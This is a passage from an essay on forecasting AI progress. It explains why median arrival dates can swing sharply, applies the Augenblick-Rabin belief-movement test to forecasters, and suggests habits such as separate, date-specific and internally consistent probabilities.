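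The forecaster gives a 45% chance to arrival between the start of 2027 and the start of 2029, and a 55% chance to arrival between the start of 2035 and the start of 2045, with each probability spread evenly over its period. The early period contributes 45 of the 50 percentage points needed for the median. The other five accumulate over the first eleventh of the later period, so her median is near the end of 2035.

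If she then reads something mildly encouraging and swaps the weights, the early period holds 55 percent of the probability. Her cumulative probability now reaches 50 percent in late October 2028, ten-elevenths of the way through that period. Moving ten percentage points has shifted her median by seven years, but her average date by just over one year.

| Chance of early arrival | Median date |
|---|---|
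| 45% | Late 2035 |
| 49% | Early 2035 |
| 51% | Late 2028 |
| 55% | Late 2028 |
| 95% | Early 2028 |

If her probability rises from 49% to 51%, a change too small for most people to notice in themselves, the median moves by more than six years. A rise from 55% to 95% takes her from mild suspicion to near certainty but moves the median by only about nine months. A newspaper that reported only her medians would treat the first change as a dramatic reversal and probably ignore the second.

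Few real forecasts have a completely empty gap, but Erdil's has a somewhat similar shape, with a late median and a sizeable chance of explosive progress this decade. Without the full forecasts, nobody can tell how much of the movement in published medians came from this effect.

### How much movement is too much?

For probabilities there is a way to check. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It uses two quantities:

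movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the forecast probability p is 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. From the first forecast until the answer is known, expected movement therefore equals the uncertainty at the start.

Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100% after the second toss, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

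Suppose a commentator gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. She raises it to 70% after an impressive launch, lowers it to 30% after a disappointing autumn, and returns to 70% after the next launch. Each change is 0.4, or 0.16 when squared, so her total movement is 0.48. Her uncertainty was 0.21 at the start and is still 0.21 now. She has already moved more than twice as much as a rational forecaster starting at 30% would expect to move before the question is resolved.

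This suggests that she is overreacting, but the 0.21 is an average, and a rational forecaster can be unlucky with the order in which evidence arrives. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 3 in 7 chance of ever reaching 70%. If the chance were higher, and the event happened 70% of the time once she got there, it would happen more than 30% of the time overall, so her first forecast would have been too low. The same limit applies to the fall back to 30% and to the second rise, so the chance of all three is at most 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 8%.

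Among a hundred perfectly rational commentators, then, as many as eight could follow this path. They would get the most attention, because people write articles about reversals and rarely about a move from 30% to 35%. A few striking cases are therefore weak evidence that forecasters generally overreact.

The test is more useful on larger samples. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement was close to the right amount. Ordinary forecasters seem to overreact, but only modestly on average.

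*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. The same person might therefore make too much of a launch-day demonstration and too little of two years of steady improvement.

The test can't show that someone has changed an expected date too often. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person, because a ten-year change may be small compared with the range of dates she considers possible. Lifland's range in August, for example, ran to 2070. Others can check a forecaster for overreaction only if she gives a probability for the same event by the same date each time.

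### Is it any better never to move?

A forecaster whose estimate never changes may be ignoring evidence, including the passage of time. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that there is a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the four years. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, 25 of those 50 percentage points have been ruled out. The other 25 are now out of a remaining 75, so the forecast should fall to 33%. To justify still saying 50%, the forecaster needs news from those two years that makes automation by 2030 look more likely.

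It can be hard to tell stubbornness from a series of small, sensible changes. Someone who goes from 50% to certainty in fifty steps of one percentage point has a total movement of only 0.005. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path with very little movement can never prove that a person is irrational, because the evidence may have arrived in tiny amounts.

Evans could therefore be right to keep the same view of how slowly companies change, because most of the news since 2023 has been about models. But the models have become much better, so an entirely unchanged view of how big AI will eventually be is harder to defend. He may have changed his mind by a few percentage points, but nobody can tell because he hasn't given a probability.

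### Habits that reduce needless swings

It helps to forecast capability, use and effects separately. A forecaster might write down these three probabilities for the end of 2028:

- A model can close a small company's monthly accounts correctly, without help, in at least eleven months out of twelve: 80%.
- A quarter of small American companies let a model do this: 20%.
- The United States has at least 10% fewer accountants than in 2026: 5%.

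If a model meets the first standard in March 2027, the forecast for that standard goes to 100%. The forecast for the second might rise to 24% and the third to 6%. If the forecaster had only a general feeling about "AI and accountants", she could have switched camps on the same news, then switched back after the next survey of slow adoption.

Giving probabilities for several fixed dates, such as "30% by 2028, 45% by 2032 and 75% by 2045", is also better than giving one median, because readers can then see whether a new forecast reflects a real change of mind.

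It also helps to decide in advance what a result would mean. Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 what would make him shorten his forecast, so his move in April followed a rule he had already published. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from his group, the AI Futures Project, invites anyone to register predictions for benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, because the group had found this useful for 2025.

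Such predictions have to be specific. *Hurtling through 2026* considers whether AI could win the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice, if it has not trained on guides to the game and has no software built specially for it. Without those conditions, people on both sides could claim to have been right. At a mid-year check, agents using specialised software had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher.

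The probabilities also have to be consistent. A forecaster at 30% might plan to move to 60% if the next model can run a shop at a profit, and to stay at 30% if it can't. That plan is inconsistent because a success would raise her forecast but a failure wouldn't lower it. If she thinks the model has a one in four chance of succeeding, a failure should take her down to 20%, since a quarter of 60 plus three-quarters of 20 is 30. She is justified in moving to 60% after a success only if she would have moved to 20% after a failure.
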